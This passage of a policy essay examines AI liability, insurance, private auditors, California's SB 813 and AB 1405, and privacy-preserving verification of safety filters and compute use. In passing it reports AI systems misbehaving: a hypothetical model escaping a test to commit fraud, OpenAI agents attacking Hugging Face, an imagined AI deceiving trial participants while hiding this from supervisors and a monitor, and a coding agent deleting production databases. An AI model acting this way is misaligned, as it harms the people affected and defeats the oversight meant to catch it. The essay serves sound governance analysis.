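Liability still restricts freedom, because the threat of a billion-dollar judgment is interference in Isaiah Berlin's sense. A developer that must pay for its customers' crimes also has a strong reason to monitor those customers.

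### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

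If a developer runs every standard test on an agent and the agent still wrecks a hospital's computer network, the hospital would probably lose a negligence case, but it would win under strict liability.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability to negligence for frontier AI. Negligence law would push developers to adopt well-established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to discover better practices. Courts wouldn't need to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Weil replies that if AI benefits people who don't pay for it, governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers.

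In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that developers should be liable for their own conduct. His example is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people online, which resembles what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face a year later. But he opposes holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become as basic a technology as the phone. Since intelligence contributes to everything people do, almost any crime could count as a foreseeable use of it.

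Ball also doubts that lawsuits would target the right defendant. A Chinese start-up built an agent called Manus on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed somebody in America, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm. Only about half the money from American injury suits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

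The comparison with phones is imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a phone company has no similar way to stop callers from lying. But a developer that feared lawsuits would probably also screen everyone's conversations. Liability for misuse is therefore much worse for privacy than liability for a developer's own accidents.

Liability could also end open-weight frontier models. Ball points out that a developer can always protect a model better by keeping the weights private, so a victim could always argue that publishing them was careless. In practice, the publisher would be strictly liable, whatever the law called it. Weil thinks a developer that published its weights could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. That may be fair to the victims, but it would hurt hobbyists and researchers who use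 open models.

### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

Liability gives a developer only a weak incentive to prevent harm greater than it could pay for. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is only $50 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth ten times its price to society, but the developer would lose money by buying it.

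Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. A richer company has more to lose, but much of an AI developer's value rests on investors' expectations of future profits, which could vanish after a disaster.

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could easily have done something far worse, he wants courts to add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' own losses. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

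Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that expected loss among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

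American courts would not award such punitive damages today, because they normally require malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts could relax the requirement of malice, and that legislatures could write the whole scheme into law before any cases arise. Even then, the Supreme Court might find the awards too large.

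The other difficulty is estimating the risk. If the jury in the example had chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion, and AI experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the danger, even if nobody states it. A jury decides after seeing how a particular system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand. This is a good reply to someone who prefers detailed regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate any more accurate.

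### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models become more dangerous. Developers would then pay for risk through their premiums as soon as they deployed a model. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough money, could not deploy. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance, although the permission would come from an insurer instead of an official.

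Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes this cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Operators also share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds similar common funds in international nuclear agreements, which recognise that private insurers can't cover the worst accidents alone. It warns that copying these funds for AI would lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

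Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants to adapt the nuclear model. Frontier developers would carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer, so their claims could not bankrupt a small business that built a product on its model. Weil rejects the upper limit. He argues that a regulator can require nuclear plants to be safe because engineers know how to make them safe, but no such knowledge exists for the most capable AI, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. An upper limit is acceptable if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but it removes developers' incentive to prevent losses above the limit, which are the losses Weil most wants them to prevent.

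Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Insurers try to prevent this by charging risky clients more, leaving them with part of each loss, inspecting their safety practices and refusing to cover the worst clients. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers improved safety and others in which they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that harm outsiders, since customers have little reason to punish a company for those.

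Trout's preferred design is a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the major developers own jointly. Each developer would then lose money if another was reckless, and no rival insurer could undercut the price. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. A single insurer would also be a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense. If every frontier developer needed its approval, an established company could use its influence over the insurer to keep a new competitor out, so developers would need a way to appeal a refusal.

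### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Many insurers are trying to keep AI risks out of ordinary business policies. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest exclusion removes cover for physical injury, property damage and advertising claims. Berkley, a large insurer, has written an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI by anyone.

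Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions. But insurers don't always use the exclusions they ask for. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions, and Carrier Management (2026) notes that nobody will know how common exclusions are until businesses renew their policies.

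These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that build frontier models. A clinic whose transcription software records the wrong dose might find that its policy no longer covers the error, and other clinics might stop using the software as a result. Insurers can thus sharply restrict the use of AI without any law, and the clinic's only remedy is to find another insurer.

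Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover some losses involving AI, though a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The wording also tends to assume that an intruder caused the loss. In April 2026, a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Such a policy might not cover that loss, because nobody had broken in.

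Frontier developers can't buy anything close to the cover that a catastrophe would require. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers particularly fear that a flaw in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thought the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims.

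A legislature that required developers to insure against $1 trillion of harm would in effect ban frontier AI, while the premiums for $50 million of coverage would hardly influence a large developer. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. That would make insurance easier to buy, but taxpayers would carry the risk that liability is supposed to place on developers. A jointly owned insurer might raise more money than the current market, though probably not enough for the worst case.

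Even a small insurance policy has some value, because insurers often test a model before they cover it. The insurer then knows something about the model that the public doesn't, and it loses money if it tested carelessly.

### Private regulators and legal protection

Other proposals would have government-licensed private bodies inspect AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a version in which the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators. These regulators devise their own rules and inspection methods and sell their services to AI companies. Every company must choose a regulator but may switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the government checks that each achieves the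 required results.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) concedes that regulatory markets would not work in all circumstances, but urges governments to add them to their options quickly. Their attraction is speed, since a private regulator can pay engineers well and replace its tests within weeks. Companies can also leave a regulator whose rules are needlessly burdensome.

Ball's 2025 proposal makes private oversight voluntary. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer may apply to any of these bodies for a certificate, and the body audits the developer once a year. In return, nobody can sue the developer for injuries or losses that other people cause by misusing its models. A developer that finds the standards too intrusive can stay out and remain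 open to those lawsuits.

The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it doesn't cover harm caused by the developer's own use of a model. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI. If a developer breaks the standards, the private body can withdraw the developer's certificate. If a private body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it has certified immediately loses protection.

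Developers can choose whether to join the scheme, but it also limits the rights of people who never agreed to it. For example, a person who loses her savings because a criminal misused a certified model can't sue the developer. Ball suggests possible changes, such as giving developers full protection only when property damage is below $500 million. Above that, courts might presume that the developer took reasonable care but allow victims to prove otherwise.

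Users have no vote on a private body's standards either. Ball's list of useful safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, so a private body could certify only developers that screen every conversation. American constitutional rights mainly restrain the government, so a customer might have no legal basis for challenging a private standard. A legislature that adopted the scheme could prevent this by forbidding the licensed bodies to require more monitoring than a public agency could.

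### What California enacted

California's governor signed two laws on private AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, was originally much closer to Ball's plan. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's source was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill lost its central bargain, which was legal protection in return for certification. An early version made certification a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators then weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and finally removed the presumption too.

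| | Ball's proposal | Early versions of SB 813 | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | A government commission | The attorney general, for three years at a time | The Government Operations Agency |
| What the bodies do | Set standards, certify developers and audit them yearly | Certify models and applications, and withdraw certificates | Assess risks for clients that choose to hire them |
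| What a developer gains in court | Immunity for misuse by others | A defence, later only a presumption of reasonable care | An audit that meets the standards counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". They must have relevant expertise, stay free of the client's control and manage conflicts of interest. The client may pay them at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, and each organization must report annually on its methods and funding.

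The law does not require developers to hire a recognised evaluator. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says it establishes independent evaluations of AI, but the text only creates a way to recognise evaluators. A 2026 draft also included a state commission that, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have published both minimum standards and more demanding ones, but the final law leaves it out. Since hiring an evaluator helps developers little in court, they may do so mainly to reassure customers and insurers, or to satisfy laws elsewhere, such as Illinois's requirement for annual audits.

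AB 1405 is stricter, but its rules apply to auditors. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone selling or conducting certain AI audits from 1 January 2029 to be registered with the state. This requirement covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a researcher who tests a public chatbot and publishes the results would probably not have to register. Auditors can't assess their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and the state can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to respond.

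Legislators also weakened this bill. An earlier version prohibited an auditor from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final law prohibits this only during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company can therefore apply for one there as soon as she finishes auditing it.

### Extinction, causation and lenient auditors

The most obvious objection to liability is that no court could award damages after an extinction. Weil's punitive damages address this by making developers pay for smaller failures first, but their effect depends on how often such failures occur. In the clinical trial example, a $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion, and if one in a hundred does, $200 billion, which the $50 billion company could not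 pay.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a system not to commit small frauds that people notice. Weil accepts this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but replies that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that developers gain most by reducing both. A jury would find that link even harder to estimate than the risk itself. Liability provides very little protection against a catastrophe that gives no warning, so some rules have to apply in advance.

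Causation is hard to prove even for ordinary harms. An attacker may combine several models, or use an open-weight model that strangers have modified many times. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself identified its agents as the attackers. A less honest developer might have kept quiet, leaving nobody to sue. Exclusive liability would settle which company in a supply chain must pay, but not whose model was involved.

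Detailed records would make causation easier to prove. But the records that would link a customer's crime to a particular model are customers' conversations, so a court that penalised developers for missing evidence would encourage them to store every conversation. Records of a developer's own agents threaten privacy much less, and they would be the relevant records in a case like Hugging Face's.

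Some harms are too indirect for courts to remedy. If one company publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and a competitor then rushes and causes an accident, Weil agrees that nobody could sensibly sue the first company. Judgments are also hard to enforce against foreign developers with few assets in the victim's country, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. Even without immunity, officials care more about losing elections than about damages that taxpayers would pay.

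A different worry about private auditors is that a company paying for its own inspection will prefer a lenient inspector. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check results, which may work for frequent harms like fraud but can't work well for catastrophes. A private regulator whose carelessness left a 1% risk of disaster each year would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years.

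Ball answers that companies will avoid a lax body if one client's disaster can strip all its clients of legal protection. This incentive works only if companies believe the commission would carry out the threat. With five to ten American companies at the frontier, one private body might certify half of them. Officials would hesitate to expose all of these to lawsuits at once, including those that did nothing wrong, and the companies would expect that hesitation.

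An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an auditor because it pays when it misjudges a client, although only up to the policy limit. The state could also assign the auditors, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. Auditors would then no longer compete to please companies, but companies could no longer leave an auditor that made unreasonable demands, so they would need a right to appeal.

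## Proving compliance without disclosing private data

The obvious way for an auditor to check a safeguard that screens customers' requests is to read the requests, but a hospital's requests may contain its patients' medical histories. Cryptographers and chip designers have found ways for a company to prove that it follows a rule without showing anyone this data. Some of these methods are already in widely used products, but the practical ones require people to trust the company that made the chip.

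### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) calls this goal structured transparency. A system achieves it to the extent that it enforces a decision about who should know what, when, and what they may do with the information. The goal is much older than computers. A secret ballot lets the public learn the result without learning how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can show that a suitcase contains no bomb without revealing what is inside.

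With most records, someone who hands over a copy can't control what the recipient does with it. She may also have to reveal more than the recipient needs to know. A woman who shows her driving licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address, and she can't cut out the date of birth because nobody would trust it on its own. Chatbot logs pose the same problem. An auditor who wants to know only whether a filter ran would get a copy of everything users wrote.

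Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts.

| Part | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without seeing it | A postal worker delivers a sealed letter |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out the original data from the result | A hospital publishes an average that reveals nothing about any one patient |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where information came from | A reader recognises the signature on a letter |
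| Output verification | An outsider can check that the processing was correct | A voter confirms that the final count includes her ballot |
| Flow governance | The people affected control who may change the arrangement | A deposit box opens only with two people's keys |

Output privacy, which concerns what published results reveal about individuals, is easy to overlook. Suppose an auditor receives only the number of requests that a filter blocked in each hospital ward every night. If only one doctor was on duty, the number reveals whether she asked something suspicious. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published figures. Adding or removing one person's data can then change the probability of publishing any given figure by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is at most 1.11, so the figure reveals very little about her. A smaller ε protects her better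 but makes the figure less accurate.

### The recursive oversight problem

Traditionally, a trusted outsider, such as a tax inspector, checks sensitive records by reading them. But the outsider then knows more than almost anyone else and could misuse that knowledge. Appointing a second overseer to watch the first doesn't help much, because the second must see the records too. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. An agency that read chatbot conversations to check companies' filters would be another doorkeeper, in Pettit's terms, and would have the same problem.

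Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, argue that output verification combined with input privacy can solve the problem. An auditor runs an agreed test on data she can't see, and receives the result with proof that the test ran correctly. The developer of a therapy app, for example, could check whether its model follows safety guidelines without learning what any user said. The proof should also identify the model that answered, since a company could otherwise pass an audit with one model and then use another.

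Somebody still has to write the test and check the program that runs it. Trusting them is much safer than trusting someone to inspect medical records, because other experts can check their work without reading the records, and each additional reader makes a record less private.

### How a trusted execution environment works

The most practical tool for proving compliance without disclosing private data is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. In an ordinary data centre, the operator controls the software that divides each machine among its customers, and that software can read their data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how a TEE prevents this and how an auditor could use one to check compliance with safety rules.

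Suppose a hospital uses a company's AI model to summarise patients' notes, and the law requires the company to pass every request through a filter that blocks questions about making weapons. An auditor could confirm this without reading any requests:

1. The auditor reads the source code and checks that no request can reach the model without passing through the filter. She builds the program herself and works out its expected measurement, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
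2. The company starts the program on a machine with a TEE. The chip isolates the program from other software and encrypts its data in memory. The operator can see that the program is busy, but not what it is working on.
3. As the program loads, the chip takes its own measurement of the software.
4. The hospital's computer sends a random number and asks for an attestation, a signed statement about which software the chip has loaded. The chip's reply includes the measurement and the random number, which shows that the statement is new. The chip signs it with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
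5. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the auditor's. If they match, it opens an encrypted session that only the program inside the TEE can read. If they don't, it sends nothing.
6. The filter checks each request inside the TEE. If the filter allows the request, the model answers it, and the program encrypts the answer, returns it and erases the request.

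The auditor can ask for an attestation at any time. If it matches, and the hospital's computers block connections to any other program, she knows all the hospital's requests go through the filter.

She doesn't know how well the filter works, so she has to test it with her own questions. She also can't tell whether the company runs an unfiltered copy of the model for another customer. As Gloria Z points out, a TEE has no information about other programs on the same machine. A regulator that wanted to check every customer's requests would also have to account for the company's computing power.

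### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company would first publish fingerprints of its filter and model, which commit it to using them without revealing how they work. With each answer, it would provide a proof that this filter and model had processed the request. Anyone could check the proof without trusting a chip maker, because its security comes from mathematics.

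The main disadvantage is slowness. According to Gloria Z, proving which model produced an answer slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. If the model ran a thousand times slower, an answer that now takes two seconds would take over half an hour.

A company could save money by proving only a random sample of its answers. Suppose it handles a million requests a day, and the auditor picks 100 answers for it to prove after it has committed itself to all of them. If proving an answer takes a thousand times as much computing as producing it, the proofs would add about 10% to the company's computing. If the company skipped the filter for 1% of requests, the auditor would have a 63% chance of catching it on any given day and would almost certainly catch it within a week. But sampling would probably miss a single exception made for a favoured customer, because the auditor would have only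 a one in 10,000 chance of picking that request.

Zero-knowledge proofs also don't hide the hospital's requests from the AI company, which needs to see a request to produce the proof. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data while it stays encrypted, could hide the requests, but it needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. For now, only TEEs are fast enough for everyday use of a large model. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for proving simple facts, such as whether a user is an adult.

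### Private AI products

Apple announced a TEE-like system in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it, and the servers delete the data after answering. The servers lack the tools administrators normally use to log in. An outside company relays the requests to hide the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without revealing who sent it.

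Apple also records the measurement of every version of the software in a public log, and phones refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't listed. Apple can add entries to the log, but others can detect it if Apple removes one. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log, download each version of the software and run it on their own computers.

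*PCC* (2024), an early independent opinion from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls Apple's design far better than many others, but notes that Apple can't train models on the data and still keep its promise to retain nothing.

WhatsApp has a similar system for summarising messages and suggesting replies. WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2025), says that the feature is optional and stores no messages, and that the user's phone checks each attestation against a log kept by another company. Meta commissioned two outside audits, which found 49 vulnerabilities in total, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

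Trail of Bits carried out one of these audits before the launch and found 28 of the 49 flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that eight were serious enough to let an attacker bypass the system's privacy protections. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were less serious. Some of the flaws involved data that affected the program but that the chip hadn't measured. The attestation would have looked valid even if someone had tampered with that data, so experts had to read the code to find the problem.

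Gloria Z lists Google among the companies with a comparable product already in use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Google's data centres now also run part of Apple's system.

Apple and Meta built these systems to convince users that nobody can read their data. The same kind of attestation could also show a regulator that a safety filter ran. Because companies want to sell privacy, they have a commercial reason to improve these systems, and a regulator could build on that work.

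### Letting outsiders study private data

An outside researcher may want to know how a company's AI system treats millions of people. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers ask such questions without receiving the data.

OpenMined ran one trial in 2023 with the French video site Dailymotion, as part of a project by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Dailymotion put data about its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server. It gave researchers fake data in the same format so that they could write and test their code. The researchers then proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive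 videos. Dailymotion reviewed their code, ran it on the real data and sent back the result. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The researchers never saw the data, which saved both sides a long legal review. But Dailymotion had supplied the data itself, and the setup had no way to prove that nothing was missing. In Trask and colleagues' terms, the setup had input privacy but weak input verification. Dailymotion could also have refused the question, which is reasonable in a voluntary trial, but a company with something to hide would refuse the questions that matter most.

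The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic took part in a more ambitious trial. The institute didn't want to reveal its biology test questions, and Anthropic didn't want to reveal the model's weights. They put both in a TEE, which produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training its model to pass them.

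However, the model and questions treated as secret were both already public. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019. Beers and Toner say that applying the method to the largest models would need significant engineering work, although they believe researchers have already solved the fundamental problems. They also argue that companies can no longer cite privacy as a conclusive reason to keep researchers out, and that the law should require access for important research. The trials are good evidence for the claim about privacy for ordinary data, but weaker evidence for frontier models.

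### Trusting the chip

The signature on an attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's keys, because anyone who controlled those keys could sign a false statement for a chip that doesn't exist. Outsiders also have no good way to check that a finished chip does what its maker claims. Some groups now publish chip designs that anyone can inspect, but a buyer still has to trust the factory to follow them. Gloria Z considers trust in the manufacturer one of the hardest problems and doesn't think anyone has settled on a solution.

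Apple reduces this dependence for the part of its system that runs in Google's data centres. For the most sensitive components, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker would have to compromise both. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware it uses there. But when it announced the expansion, it was still phasing in the full set of protections.

Large models make verification harder because they don't fit in a single TEE. A company has to spread them over several chips, and each chip needs its own attestation and an encrypted connection to the others. A user's computer has to check every chip, because one unprotected chip could expose the user's request.

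Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found ways around TEE protections. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, which the operator always has. A TEE still protects a hospital well against a curious employee or a careless programmer at the AI company. It would be much less reliable under a treaty between rival states, because a government might control the data centre and be able to pressure the chip maker.

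Even a flawed TEE gives users more privacy than an ordinary cloud service, whose operator can read everything. But it becomes dangerous if people rely on it too much. A legislature might require everyone to send private files through a government-approved filter because the TEE is supposed to keep them secret. If the TEE failed, it would expose files that people would otherwise have kept at home.

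### A filter that nobody can see into

Even if the hardware works perfectly, someone might change what the filter looks for. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by fourteen security experts, raises this objection to client-side scanning, in which a program on a person's phone searches for illegal material and reports it. Some governments liked the idea because the police could get evidence while messages stayed encrypted. The paper argues that a scanner for images of child abuse could search for pictures of a protest as soon as somebody added them to its list, and users wouldn't notice because the list has to be secret.

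There is a precedent for software that monitors more than its stated purpose requires. In 2009, China ordered a program called Green Dam to be installed on new computers. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for and reported terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement.

A weapons filter in front of a cloud model is less intrusive than a scanner on a phone because it checks only what people send to the model, while the scanner could also search notes they never meant to share. But a law that required filters on open-weight models would put the filters on people's own computers, where the objection to phone scanners fully applies. Wherever a filter runs, anyone who can change it can also extend it to other topics. Users would notice if it began to refuse questions about protests, but if it silently flagged those questions for the police, a TEE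 would hide the change.

Defenders of such filters can reply that a public log like Apple's would prevent this. Changing the filter would change its measurement, so users' devices would reject the new version until it appeared in the log. This protects against secret changes, provided the log covers everything that affects the filter. Some filters are language models, and a company can change what they block by adding a sentence to their instructions. NCC Group (2025), the other firm that audited WhatsApp's system, therefore examined the proofs for these instructions as well as for the software.

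But outsiders can see from the log that a filter has changed, not necessarily what it now detects. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new entry, so a broadened filter could run for that long before outsiders could examine it. The company also has a good reason to keep a weapons filter secret, because an attacker with a copy could try thousands of wordings at home until one got through. But if the filter is secret, outsiders can't check what it blocks. Abelson and colleagues conclude that this kind of secrecy is incompatible with accountability.

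The trial with GPT-2 suggests a partial solution. Civil liberties groups could test each new version of the filter inside a TEE with their own secret questions about abortion, religion and politics. They would see which questions it flagged but couldn't copy the filter. Users' devices could then reject any version the groups hadn't approved. These tests would catch a filter that blocked a whole political subject, but they could easily miss a narrow target such as one dissident's name. If the hidden target affected one question in a million, 10,000 random test questions would have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

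A log also can't stop a government that widens the filter openly. Apple fully controls the software on its private servers, so a law could order it to approve a new version. Abelson and colleagues note that Apple has given in to governments before, for example by removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store. A log makes such a change public, which gives people a chance to object or leave, but only if they live where objecting is safe.

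### What happens when the filter flags a request

The auditor in the hospital example never sees any requests, but somebody else might see the ones that the filter flags.

| What the program does | Who learns about the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and erases it | Nobody except the user | An attacker can reword the question and try again |
| Adds it to an anonymous count | The auditor, who sees only a total | Nobody can identify the attacker |
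| Sends it to a second private system | Nobody, unless that system flags it too | Both systems may make the same mistake |
| Sends it to a human reviewer | The company's staff, and perhaps the police | Staff read innocent people's requests |

Suppose the hospital sends 100,000 requests a month and the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000. A human reviewer would read 100 innocent requests a month, many of them about patients, and probably wouldn't find any attackers. Gloria Z suggests sending flagged requests to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules. If that system cleared 95% of the innocent requests, the reviewer would read five a month.

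Refusing and erasing requests protects privacy best, and may be enough if the filter is hard to bypass. However, a program that keeps no records can't detect when someone splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and asks them over several weeks. Detecting that would require a history of each person's requests, which these private systems are supposed to avoid keeping.

Apple tried to limit human review in its 2021 plan to search phones for images of child abuse. Child protection organisations in two countries had to supply an image before it went on the list of images to search for. Apple could learn nothing until a phone had 30 matches. An employee would then check low-resolution copies of the matching images before anyone told the authorities. Apple delayed the plan after researchers found ways to fool its image matching, and later dropped it.

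The threshold of 30 would protect most people well. Someone who sent 1,000 requests a year, with one in 1,000 wrongly flagged, would have about one false alarm a year and would almost never reach 30. But if the filter wrongly flagged 5% of a toxicologist's 1,000 requests, she would have 50 false alarms, and a stranger would read the flagged requests. An attacker who needed only one dangerous answer could stop long before the thirtieth flag. A threshold therefore works much better for detecting collections of illegal images than for detecting dangerous questions about weapons.

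Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple could also have lowered the threshold under pressure from a government. A legislature that allowed human review could make a secret change harder by requiring companies to put the threshold in the software that the chip measures. Any change would then appear in the public log before it took effect.

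## Monitoring computing power without reading its contents

Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Filters and audits apply to models that already exist, but a government may want to know when somebody starts to train a very large model. The machines that do the training are much easier to notice than the people planning it. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can count the chips a customer uses without looking at what the customer runs on them, much as an electricity company reads a meter without searching the house.

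### Why regulators count chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical options, gives three reasons why computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. A large training run needs a lot of equipment and electricity, which are hard to hide. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips in 2023, so governments can keep those chips from some buyers. And engineers can count a chip's operations, whereas an algorithm has no obvious unit of measurement.

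A high compute threshold exempts almost everybody. On the assumptions used earlier, someone who rented eight H100 chips and ran them day and night would need nearly 1,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required reports about clusters of connected chips, but only those capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes tens of thousands of H100s, far more than any student or small business has.

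Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their colleagues made an influential case for compute governance in 2024. Ansari reports that they also warned it could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. For example, corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register of chips. How serious these dangers are depends largely on what information the government collects.

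### Usage records and customer content

In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) distinguishes usage records from customer content. Usage records show who rented which chips, for how long, and how they paid. Content is whatever the customer puts on the machines, including training data, code and model weights. If a hospital trains a model on brain scans, the scans are content, while the provider's usage records might show that the hospital rented 200 chips for three weeks.

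Cloud providers already keep usage records, which they need for billing, but they often can't read the content. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the market, all let customers encrypt their data and run their work inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Microsoft also promises not to build back doors into its own security. A law requiring providers to report on content could force them to break the protection they sell.

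### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

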